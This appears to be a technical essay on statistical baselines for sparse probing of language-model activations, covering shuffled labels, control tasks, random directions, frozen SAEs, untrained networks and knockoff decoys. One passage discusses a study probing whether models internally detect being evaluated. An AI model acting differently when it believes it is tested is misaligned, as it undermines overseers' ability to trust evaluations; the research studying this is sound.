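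A shuffle can also change too little. Applying the same shuffle to the labels in every sentence only renames the classes, leaving the classifier as accurate as before. *ParaGeo* (2026), a study of paralinguistic variation in speech, such as tone of voice, shuffles its 80 class labels separately within each sentence. Accuracy on the shuffled labels averaged 1.2%, about what guessing gives, compared with 9.5% on the real labels. None of the 1,000 shuffles reached 9.5%, so the p-value was 1/1001.

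Grouping can also control for a nuisance variable, something uninteresting that happens to predict the label. Suppose a researcher probes for animal names, and these are rarer than other words. An ordinary shuffle also breaks the link between the label and word frequency, so a unit that only detects rare words will score above the shuffled baseline.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tested whether a language model's output weights for each token reveal categories such as animals. In one control, they shuffled labels only among tokens with similar frequency, length and other surface properties, which preserved any relationship between the labels and these properties. In another, they probed for random sets of words that matched the real categories in these properties. Both controls would work equally well for activations.

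Another option is to measure how well the nuisance variables predict the label and subtract that accuracy from the activation probe's. Braun found that, with no memorisation present, subtracting the accuracy of a probe on surface features gave false alarms in 3% of runs with 96 features and in 99% with 1,200. Adding features made the surface probe less accurate, because it had to estimate more weights from the same data, so the model's activations looked better by comparison.

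Braun then subtracted a baseline obtained by splitting the unseen questions into two dissimilar halves. In one test on a real model, this gave a p-value of 0.0075. That p-value was calculated as if the baseline were exact, but when Braun repeated the split with different random seeds, the baseline varied more than the shuffled scores did. Allowing for this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. When a correction is estimated, the shuffled results must also include its uncertainty.

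### Control tasks

Shuffled labels create a task that no probe can learn, because the label of a new example is unrelated to its content. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) wanted a random task that a probe could learn, but only by memorising words. They started with part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. If they drew the adjective tag for "run", it was labelled an adjective in every sentence of both the training and the test data.

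They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On the activations of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's high accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because the probe could have learned most of the tags word by word.

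To adapt this to a sparse probe, a researcher could give a random half of the vocabulary the label 1, rerun the search, and score the best k latents on new documents. This would measure how well a few latents that each detect a particular word can pick out the words on an arbitrary list. Holding out words as well as documents would be a stricter test, because no probe can predict the random label of a word missing from its training data better than chance, while a probe for animal names might correctly classify one that was missing.

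In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. But knowing a language partly means memorising facts about words. The control task is also unrealistically simple, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in the control task.

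They propose comparing the activations R with a reduced version c(R) that retains only which word it is. The gain is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

where I is mutual information and T is the tag. They estimated it for BERT, using a fixed vector for each word as the reduced version. In English, BERT's activations removed only an extra 4.4% of the uncertainty about the tag. In six of the eleven languages they tested, the estimated gain was slightly negative. The true gain can't be negative, so the probes had evidently failed to extract everything that the activations contained.

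Pimentel and colleagues also argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, because it gives the best estimate of the information present. That advice doesn't suit sparse probes, which are meant to test whether a few units are enough, because a more powerful probe would test something else.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, question whether control accuracy measures the probe itself. If it did, a probe should learn the random tags equally well from any activations. They tested this on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomised weights, using three kinds of probe. One of these, the prompting probe, trains extra activations placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag, without a separate classifier.

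| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, randomised GPT-2 | Random tags, randomised GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Neural network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

All three probes learned the random tags much less well from the randomised model, so control accuracy depends on the activations too. The two baselines also support different conclusions about which probe to trust. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, which suggests that it memorises the most, but it also learns the least from the randomised model, which suggests that the probe itself contributes the least to the result.

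Hewitt and Liang's results show a similar dependence. The same linear probe had a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 26.0 on the first, and they suggest that individual words are harder to identify from the second layer. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes on the same activations. A difference between two layers or models may only mean that individual words are easier to identify from one of them.

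### What a probe can beat these baselines with

If a sparse probe beats noise and shuffled labels on new documents, the association it uses generalises, but it may be very weak. With 4,000 independent passages, a latent whose correlation with the label is 0.10 easily beats the best noise match, although it would classify only about 54% of passages correctly.

The association may also come from how someone assembled the dataset, as with the latent that distinguished ChatGPT's writing by its punctuation. Saveliev and colleagues warn that an irrelevant property that predicts the label will pass every shuffled-label test, just as a real signal does.

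Shuffling the labels also removes every real signal at once, so it doesn't show how often useless latents enter a probe alongside useful ones. This is why Saveliev and colleagues shuffle labels to test each feature's own score, but not to test its weight in a fitted model.

Units in an untrained network and arbitrary units in a trained one can beat noise-input and shuffled-label baselines, so beating them isn't evidence of learned information or a privileged unit. A baseline for either claim has to preserve the link between activations and labels that comes from the text itself, which noise and shuffling both break.

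## Random directions and untrained networks as baselines

McShane and Wyner's random sequences had no connection with temperature. A random direction in a language model is a different kind of baseline because the researcher applies random weights w to real activations x, so the result, w · x, depends on the text. If w · x happens to be higher for French passages than for others, it will probably be higher for new French passages too.

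A *random dictionary* is a large set of random directions that a researcher searches in place of neurons or SAE latents. The best of these directions can do much better than noise units on new text. Their score measures how well a search can do with arbitrary directions when the activations already contain the information.

### Luck in the examples and luck in the directions

A noise unit's match with a concept depends on which passages are in the sample. A random direction can also match because the researcher happened to draw one that points slightly towards the concept. That match persists however many passages the researcher collects, so testing on held-out passages or shuffling the labels doesn't expose it as luck.

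The cosine between two directions measures how closely they point the same way. A correlation is also a cosine, so the formula for the best noise match applies again, with the number of activations d in place of the number of observations:

t ≈ √(2 ln(p)/d)

In the 2,304 dimensions of a Gemma-2-2B layer, a single random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 (1/√2304) with any given concept direction. The best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.10, or 0.09 with Zhang's correction for finite samples.

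To turn this into an accuracy, suppose that half the passages are French and that the activations in each class have a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. Take that spread as the unit, and put the class averages μ units either side of their midpoint, along the concept direction. A probe on a direction with cosine t then has an accuracy of

Φ(tμ)

The best random direction reaches 0.69 only if tμ is about 0.50, which means μ is about 5. A single random direction would then typically score 0.54.

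The best of 73,728 noise units also scored 0.69 on 100 training passages, but only the random direction would keep that score on new passages. A new dictionary would have a different best direction with a similar score, because by the same calculation the best score varies by only about one percentage point between dictionaries.

### Unequal variance

A μ of 5 is implausibly large, because a probe along the concept direction itself would then make fewer than one error in a million passages. If such a probe detects a concept with 95% accuracy, μ is only 1.64, and the best random direction would score 0.56.

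Random directions can do better than this because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In general, the accuracy of a cut-off on w · x is

Φ(|w · Δ| / √(wᵀΣw))

where Δ is half the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance of the activations within a class. The numerator is the separation between the classes along w, and the denominator is the spread along w.

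Suppose the concept direction has c times the average variance, and no single direction dominates. A random direction mixes all the others, so its spread is close to average. But for a concept to be detectable with 95% accuracy in its own direction, its class averages must be √c times further apart than in a direction of average variance. The best random direction therefore has an accuracy of Φ(tμ√c). With μ = 1.64, this accuracy reaches 0.69 when c is about 9.4, although the concept direction then holds only 0.4% of the total variance. When c is 0.1, the accuracy is 0.52. Random dictionaries should thus be strong baselines for broad differences such as language or topic, which probably account for a lot of variance, and weak ones for subtle differences.

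Many language models produce unusually large activations at a few tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, these activations put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. Projecting activations onto almost any random direction then mostly measures that component.

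When the first component dominates the activations, it can make a random baseline much too high or much too low. Delisle and Tan used each of 32 random directions to predict properties of the text, and took the 95th percentile of the variance explained as the baseline. In Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline for how surprising the next token was fell from 32% to 0.8% when they drew only directions perpendicular to the first component. The high figure is probably because that component mainly marks the first token of a text in Llama, and what follows the first token is hard to predict. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same change raised the baseline for how common the current token is from 0.1% to 4.8%, because the dominant component had masked information in the rest of each direction.

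### SAEs with frozen parts

An SAE has two sets of directions, the encoder's for reading the activations and the decoder's for rebuilding them. Alongside an experiment on artificial data with known features, Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE on real activations with one of these sets wholly or partly random:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the decoder keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder trains normally.
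- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder trains normally.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder keeps its random directions, and only the decoder and the thresholds for firing train.

For sparse probing, they ranked the latents by mean difference and fitted a linear probe to the top one or top five. The concepts included professions, languages, programming languages, product sentiment and news topics. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs, a common type, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

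| SAE | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, the Frozen Decoder baseline scores 0.69 in sparse probing, against 0.72 for trained SAEs, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scores 0.73 in causal editing, also against 0.72. Each baseline does clearly worse on the other test. Korznikov and colleagues combine the two better scores when they summarise the baselines as matching trained SAEs on both tests.

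A sparse probe uses only the latents' activations, which depend on the encoder. Training shaped the encoder in the Frozen Decoder SAE, so the 0.69 is the score of a learned detector whose decoder direction is random. Only the Frozen Encoder tests what a probe can do with random detectors. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, and two types of SAE, it averaged 0.68 with one latent, compared with 0.77 for trained SAEs. With five latents, the averages were 0.77 and 0.87. Random detectors therefore provided about two thirds of the trained SAEs' improvement over guessing.

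The paper's statistical tests support the same conclusion. The fully trained SAE was significantly better than the frozen version in 21 of 30 comparisons of one-latent probes and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. Each test had only three training runs per SAE, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it seems. A decoder direction that starts perpendicular to a concept direction can turn until their cosine is 0.6 and still keep a cosine of 0.8 with its own starting direction, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. A cosine of 0.6 is about six times that of the best of 73,728 random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any decoder direction starting within a cosine of 0.8 of a given concept direction is practically zero, but a direction can be useful without being that close. They also raised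 the minimum cosine with the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with the concept. The probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

In the interpretability test, a language model described 200 latents of each SAE from the texts that activated them most, and a second model used each description to predict which texts would activate the latent. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The Frozen Encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Here too, only the baseline with a trained encoder came close to the trained SAE.

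The causal-editing test involved replacing some of the latent values for one word with those for another, for example "Tokyo" for "Paris", to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. A trained mask determined which latents were replaced. The score averages success at changing the intended fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. At the other Gemma layer and in Llama, the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines about 0.48 to 0.52. None of the SAEs edited facts well at these layers, so their similar scores are little evidence about random directions.

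Results also depend on how researchers draw the random directions. Korznikov and colleagues drew some uniformly and others with the same covariance as the activations. At layer 12, the Frozen Encoder explained 48% of the variance in the activations with uniform directions but only 11% with matched ones. A dominant component in the activations may cause this gap. Delisle and Tan found that one component held 78% of the variance in a middle layer of the same model. A direction drawn to match such activations typically has a cosine of about 0.8 with that component, so many of the directions in a dictionary of 73,728 would be close to one another.

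### Whether the latents match by chance

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing scores to the size of the dictionary. With tens of thousands of latents, they write, "some will inevitably correlate with concept clusters by chance". "By chance" could mean that the correlation depends on which examples were sampled or on which directions the latents happen to have.

Luck in the examples can't explain the scores, because the benchmark that they followed, SAEBench, scores probes on held-out texts.

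The Frozen Encoder reads real activations along arbitrary directions, so its score could plausibly come from some of those directions being useful by chance. Chance doesn't explain the Frozen Decoder's score, because its encoder could learn useful detectors from 500 million tokens of text.

Dictionary size probably matters less than how widely a layer separates the classes. In the example with equal variance, reducing the dictionary from 73,728 directions to 2,304 lowers the best accuracy only from 0.69 to 0.66. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 activations per layer, so even with a dictionary of 131,072 directions, the best cosine is 0.08, lower than in Gemma. Yet the Frozen Encoder scored 0.71 on Llama with BatchTopK, compared with 0.64 at Gemma's layer 12.

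These calculations apply only roughly to SAE latents, which fire on few tokens and so lose most of the small differences that a weighted sum would preserve. Averaging over a text's tokens recovers some of this information.

### Random directions on clinical trials

Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, compared SAE latents with a fully untrained random dictionary. The task was to predict from a clinical trial's registered plan whether the trial would finish or stop early. Shen took activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and passed them through either an SAE with 65,536 latents or 65,536 random directions. In both cases, Shen kept the 24 strongest activations for each token and recorded which units were active anywhere in the plan.

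A probe on 162 SAE latents had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 64.8%, compared with 62.9% for a probe on 162 random directions. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.2 to 4.9 points, so the SAE's advantage could be due to chance. The random directions also came from a larger pool, which gave them more chances of a good match. Shen excluded directions and latents that were too rare or too common, which left about 38,000 random directions. Only about 1,500 SAE latents remained, because they also had to have a meaning that a language model could name reliably.

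A second task, predicting how many people would take part in a trial, showed a clearer difference. The Lasso kept 107 SAE latents and had an average error of 363 participants. On the random dictionary it kept 408 directions and had an error of 361. When Shen limited the random probe to its 107 strongest directions, the error rose to 379, hardly better than the 382 from always predicting the median. The random directions therefore contained the same useful information as the latents, but the probe needed about four times as many of them to extract it. For a sparse probe this is an important difference, since the point is to find a concept in a few units. (Neither probe was very accurate, and the Lasso chose its penalty separately for each pool, so the ratio of four is approximate.)

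Shen also searched for the single unit that best detected each of 167 clinical attributes, such as pregnancy, allergy or alcohol abuse, which experts had labelled in 1,000 trials. Shen chose each unit using half of the trials and scored it on the other half. SAE latents had an average F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.22 for random directions. F1 was above 0.5 for 58 attributes with SAE latents and for 19 with random directions.

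Because both pools had 65,536 candidates, this is good evidence that many of the SAE latents are privileged units. The SAE's lead is also larger than in the one-latent probes of Korznikov and colleagues, although the scores aren't directly comparable. One likely reason is that clinical attributes are narrower than languages or news topics, so they account for less of the variance and are harder to detect with random directions.

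Single activations did even worse, with an average F1 of 0.14. Shen calls them neurons, but they are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. The result is therefore not evidence that MLP neurons would do badly.

Random directions were also harder to describe than SAE latents. A language model wrote a name for each unit in the trial-completion probe, and a second model used the name to pick out the passages that activated the unit. The second model succeeded for 46% of the SAE latents and 20% of the random directions. When the test included passages that activated the unit only weakly, these rates fell to 25% and 4%. Korznikov and colleagues' Frozen Encoder was also hard to interpret.

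### Untrained transformers

Unlike an untrained network, a random dictionary still uses everything the language model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs on trained and untrained Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to about 7 billion weights.

The researchers removed the effects of training in three ways. First, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. Second, they did the same but kept the embeddings, the learned lists of numbers that a model first uses to represent each token. Third, they used the model as it was before training began. As a control, they kept the trained weights but fed the model fresh noise in place of every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated inputs.

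For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents and then used the descriptions to judge whether the right tokens were marked in sample texts. The randomised networks scored close to the trained ones, while the noise-input control scored near chance. A good description therefore shows that a latent responds to something consistent in the text, but this can happen even if the network has learned nothing.

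A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose an input is a sum of a few active directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is still a sum of a few active directions, though the directions have changed. Text has this structure from the start because each position holds one token out of tens of thousands. An SAE can therefore recover sparse, describable latents from a random network. Heap and colleagues left open whether this effect or the amplification they saw in small artificial examples matters more in transformers.

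The latents differed in a way that the interpretability scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵥ ln pᵥ

where pᵥ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token v in its strongest examples. H is zero for a latent that fires on only one token. In the trained networks it rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents there respond to more abstract features of the text. In the randomised networks it stayed low. The entropy isn't a direct measure of abstraction, since the noise-input control had the highest entropy of all.

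The first version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and stated without qualification that random and trained transformers produce similarly interpretable latents. The later title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, attributes the problem to the metrics. The later version claims only that the scores are similar in many settings, so a high score doesn't by itself show that an SAE has found something the model learned. The entropy results support this narrower claim because they reveal a difference between trained and random networks.

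Sparse probes may reveal such differences more easily than descriptions do, because a probe has to find a particular concept, while a description can fit whatever a latent detects. Li, Cotterell and Sachan's results on randomised GPT-2 show that ordinary probes can reveal them.

The choice of untrained network affects what this comparison means. Keeping the embeddings preserves what the model learned about individual words, so the baseline tests what the later layers add. Randomising the embeddings as well removes everything the model learned. Resetting the model to its state before training also changes the size of the weights, and Heap and colleagues found that this version resembled the trained model less than the versions that kept the weights the same size.

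Training also changes how variance is distributed. In the middle of Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that the first component held 92% of the variance after training but only about 4% in untrained copies. If a one-latent probe does better in the trained network, part of the difference may come from how well the selection method works when variance is so uneven. Researchers can check this by also comparing probes that use all the activations, since these don't depend on selecting a few units.

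### Baselines that are too easy

Some studies compare their result with one random direction instead of the best of many. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of 0.02 with any concept direction, so it usually scores near chance, and almost any direction related to the text will score higher.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested whether six models internally distinguish tests from ordinary conversations. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, this direction separated benchmark questions from real users' prompts with an AUC above 0.7. They also tried a random probe and concluded from it that the separation was specific to evaluation awareness.

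The random probe is evidence that arbitrary directions don't separate the prompts as well as the tested direction does. But a direction that detects formal wording or a typical benchmark format could also do better than a random one. A stricter control would be to compute directions in the same way from pairs of prompts that differ in something else, such as formality, and measure how well those directions separate the two sets.

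Heidari and colleagues used a stricter baseline for another question, whether the direction's score for a prompt predicts how openly the model's answer mentions being tested. They took the strongest correlation at any layer for their direction, and gave a random direction the same choice of layers. The highest correlation for their direction was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B, where the random direction reached 0.134. In four of the six models, the random direction had the stronger correlation.

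Choosing SAE latents at random is another easy baseline. Delisle and Tan trained probes to classify texts by sentiment, topic and emotion in eight models. With 20 latents chosen for how much they revealed about the label, the probes averaged between 74% and 81%, depending on the model. With 20 latents chosen at random, they averaged between 46% and 48%, where guessing would score about 35%. A single selected latent also did better than 20 random ones, with averages from 56% to 63%. This comparison measures how much selecting the latents helps. It can't show that SAE latents are better than random directions, because 20 directions selected in the same way from many random ones would also beat 20 random directions taken without selection.

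The problem is worse when researchers remove a direction from the activations. In d-dimensional activations, removing a random direction reduces the squared distance between any two class averages by a fraction 1/d on average. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) removed directions for 17 concepts in 29 models. Removing the concept's own direction reduced the separation between the classes by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction.

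The concept direction's effect is about 950 times as large as a random direction's. In a model twice as wide, the random effect would be half as large, so the ratio would double even if the concept direction's effect stayed the same. Henry notes that the ratio depends on width and does not treat it as an effect size.

A random direction also contains little of the activations' variance, so removing it barely affects the model. Delisle and Tan found that removing a random direction in Qwen-2.5-7B raised the prediction error from 2.58 to 2.59, while removing the first component raised it to 8.44. A fairer control would change the activations by about as much as removing the concept direction does.

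### Which claim each baseline tests

The table lists what each baseline leaves intact and what a researcher can conclude from beating it on new text.

| Baseline | What stays learned | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The same search in an untrained network | nothing in the language model | learned information |
| An equal search of a random dictionary | the language model | a privileged unit |
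| Frozen Encoder SAE | the language model, the SAE's decoder and thresholds | a privileged unit |
| Frozen Decoder SAE | the language model and the SAE's encoder | an effect of training the decoder |
| Randomly chosen latents | the language model and the whole SAE | a benefit from the search |
| One random direction | the language model | a better match than a typical direction |

Before repeating the search on the untrained network, the researcher has to train a new SAE on that network's activations, because an SAE trained on the original model wouldn't fit them. A random dictionary needs no training, so drawing 20 or more takes little compute. If the real latent beats the best direction in every random dictionary, the researcher can calculate a p-value as in a permutation test.

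A latent can outperform random directions without containing learned information. For example, a single-token latent from an untrained network would probably detect its token better than any random direction. Training can also separate French from English so widely that arbitrary directions detect French, so a latent that detects it may do no better than they do. A claim that one latent is where the model represents French therefore requires that latent to outperform both random directions and latents from an untrained network.

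## Adding decoy features to count false finds

A probe with 16 latents can beat every baseline described so far even if several of its latents contribute nothing, because the others make up for them. To estimate how many of the selected latents are false finds, researchers add *decoys* to the candidate pool. A decoy is an artificial candidate with no information of its own about the label. The search applies the same selection rule to decoys and real latents, so the number of decoys it selects suggests how many useless latents it has also selected. McShane and Wyner's mixed pool of proxies and noise was a rough version of this test.

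### Noise columns

The simplest decoy is a column of random numbers. Suppose a latent is unrelated to the label, and a researcher adds l noise columns with the same distribution as the latent. Each of the l + 1 columns is then equally likely to match the label best, so the latent beats all the noise columns with probability

1/(l + 1)

Sinha, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) prove this for any importance measure in *When Features Beat Noise*, provided that there are no ties and that swapping the latent's score with a decoy's doesn't change their joint distribution. Decoys made by randomly reordering the latent's values meet the second condition.

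A useless latent has a 1% chance of beating all 99 noise columns, so in a pool of 73,728 useless latents, about 737 would do so. Reducing that number to one takes about as many noise columns as latents, but adding columns also makes it harder for useful latents to beat them all.

Sinha and colleagues try to compensate for having only a few noise columns by resampling the data many times. In each resample they subtract the best noise score from the candidate's score, and then test whether the differences tend to be positive. However, all the resamples come from the same data and noise columns. A useless latent that happens to match the labels in the original data will also match them in most resamples, so the test can count the same chance match many times.

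### Why correlated candidates need better decoys

Independent noise is too weak a decoy when candidates are correlated. Barber and Candès (2015) demonstrated this in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* with 100 candidates and 300 observations. Every pair of candidates had a correlation of 0.3, and the target was a scaled sum of the first 30 candidates plus noise. They made the decoys by shuffling the rows of the whole table, which preserved the correlations among the decoys but removed any correlation between decoys and real candidates.

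In this simulation, each of the 70 irrelevant candidates has a correlation of about 0.51 with the target because it resembles the 30 relevant ones. The relevant candidates have a correlation of about 0.55, while a decoy typically reaches only 0.06. The Lasso therefore picked many irrelevant candidates before it picked any decoys, so the decoy count greatly underestimated the number of false finds. Barber and Candès aimed for a *false discovery rate* (the expected share of selected candidates that are false finds) of 20%, but with the reordered decoys the actual rate was 45.6%.

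Those irrelevant candidates are false finds only in the sense that they add no information about the target once the other candidates are known. Each would still predict the target on new data. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) uses this stricter standard, calling a candidate *null* if the target is independent of it given all the other candidates.

By this definition, even a perfect French detector is null if the pool contains an exact duplicate, because each adds no information once the other is known. A candidate can also be useful without predicting anything by itself. If two latents fire independently, each on a random half of the passages, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them fires, neither correlates with the label, but together they determine it.

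### Knockoffs

A *knockoff* is a decoy that imitates one particular candidate, including its correlations with all the others. Write X₁, …, X_p for the candidates, Y for the label and X̃₁, …, X̃_p for the knockoffs. Candès and colleagues require two properties:

1. Swapping any set of candidates with their own knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all 2p columns unchanged.
2. Given the real candidates, the knockoffs are independent of the label. This holds automatically if the researcher makes them without looking at the labels.

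The first property is called exchangeability. If the candidates have variance 1 and correlation matrix Σ, it implies

corr(X̃ⱼ, X̃ₖ) = corr(Xⱼ, X̃ₖ) = Σⱼₖ for j ≠ k,  corr(Xⱼ, X̃ⱼ) = 1 − sⱼ

so an irrelevant latent that resembles a real French detector gets a knockoff that resembles the detector equally closely. The number sⱼ controls how much a knockoff differs from its own original. For Gaussian candidates with mean zero, these correlations are enough to ensure exchangeability, and the researcher can draw the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution with

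mean X − XΣ⁻¹S and covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S

where X is the row of real values for one passage and S is the diagonal matrix of the sⱼ.

A large sⱼ makes it easier to tell a useful latent from its knockoff, but correlations between the candidates limit how large it can be. The *equicorrelated* construction uses the same value for every candidate, the smaller of 1 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. For two latents with a correlation of 0.6, s is 0.8, and each knockoff has a correlation of only 0.2 with its original. At a correlation of 0.99, s falls to 0.02, and each knockoff is almost a copy of its original.

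The researcher then fits a model to all 2p columns and compares each candidate with its knockoff. With the Lasso, the usual statistic is

Wⱼ = |bⱼ| − |b̃ⱼ|

where bⱼ and b̃ⱼ are the two coefficients. Other measures of importance also work, as long as swapping a candidate with its knockoff reverses the sign of its own W and leaves the rest unchanged. A useful candidate will tend to have a large positive W. For a null candidate, exchangeability means that the original and the knockoff are equally likely to win, so the sign of W is a fair coin flip, whatever its size.

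The number of knockoffs that win by at least t therefore estimates how many null candidates win by at least t. The *knockoff+* rule selects every candidate with Wⱼ ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest t among the sizes of the nonzero Wⱼ for which

(1 + number of Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

and q is the target false discovery rate. If no t satisfies this, the rule selects nothing.

To see why this works, let V⁺ be the number of null candidates with W ≥ τ and V⁻ the number with W ≤ −τ. The share of false finds in the list is V⁺ divided by the number selected, and the rule ensures that this is at most

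q · V⁺/(1 + V⁻)

Barber and Candès proved that the fraction V⁺/(1 + V⁻) is at most one on average, even though the data determine τ. The false discovery rate is therefore at most q. In their simulation with correlated candidates, knockoffs had a rate of 12.3%, safely below the 20% target. (They used a slightly less strict rule without the added 1.)

Candès and colleagues extended the guarantee to any relationship between the label and the candidates, and to pools with more candidates than observations. Their version requires the observations to be independent and the researcher to know the joint distribution of the candidates. The guarantee limits the average share of false finds over repeated studies, so any one list may contain a larger share.

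### A worked example

Suppose the pool has 12 latents, the target rate is 0.25, and the knockoff statistics are

2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 1.2, −1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, −0.5, 0.3, −0.2

The table shows the calculation for some of the possible thresholds.

| t | Knockoffs that win by at least t | Latents that win by at least t | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 4 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
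| 0.8 | 1 | 7 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 8 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 9 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 9 | 4/9 = 0.44 |

The thresholds 1.2 and 0.6 both meet the target. The rule uses the smaller one and selects eight latents. One knockoff beat its latent by at least 0.6, so about one of the eight is probably null, but we can't tell which one from the knockoffs.

Because the numerator is never less than 1, any nonempty list must contain at least 1/q latents. With a target of q = 0.1, knockoff+ selects either no latents or at least ten, so it can't confirm a claim about a single French neuron.

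### Knockoffs for SAE latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to the small language model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. An SAE at one layer provided 32,768 latents, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. He made equicorrelated Gaussian knockoffs and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs. With a target rate of 0.1, knockoff+ set the threshold at 0.158 and selected 129 latents.

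These numbers determine how many knockoffs won by as much as the selected latents. If m latents had a W of −0.158 or lower, the rule required

(1 + m)/129 ≤ 0.1

so m was at most 11. Barring ties, it was exactly 11, because with 10 or fewer the next lower threshold would also have met the target. If the knockoffs were valid, about 11 of the 129 latents are therefore false finds.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. He also reports a "signal-to-noise ratio" of 5.40, which is the average W of the selected latents divided by the average absolute value of W among the rest. The selection itself inflates this ratio, since every selected latent has a W of at least 0.158. Selecting the top quarter of pure Gaussian noise would give a ratio of about 2. The comparison between 129 latents and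 11 knockoffs is better evidence, as is the number of latents with a positive W, which was 332 of the 512. If all the latents were null, about 256 would have a positive W, with a standard deviation of 11.

He interprets the latents with the most negative W, down to −0.445, as actively misleading. But half the null latents should have a negative W, and a few of these will be strongly negative by chance. Knockoff+ relies on such latents to estimate the number of false finds.

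The reported accuracy of 77.4% is also hard to interpret, because it was measured on the training data. A figure caption attributes it to the selected latents alone, but the main text attributes it to all 1,024 columns. An unpenalized linear fit to 1,024 columns of noise would classify about 72% of 4,096 training sentences correctly, and a fit to the best 129 of 512 noise columns about 62%. The latents probably do predict sentiment, but measuring how well requires held-out sentences.

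### Gaussian copies of sparse latents

The most serious problem is that the knockoffs violate the exchangeability condition. One of the selected latents is exactly zero on all but 5.2% of the sentences. A Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero, so counting zeros would tell the two columns apart. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) measures such violations by comparing how often a latent and its knockoff take the values a and b with how often they take b and a. Here the latent is often zero while the knockoff is 0.3, but the latent is essentially never 0.3 while the knockoff is zero, so the violation is as large as this measure allows.

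It is hard to know how much this affected the result. A penalised regression can treat a column with a few large values differently from a Gaussian one, so a null latent may no longer be equally likely to win or lose against its knockoff. The rule underestimates the number of false finds in the list if null latents win more often, and overestimates it if they lose more often.

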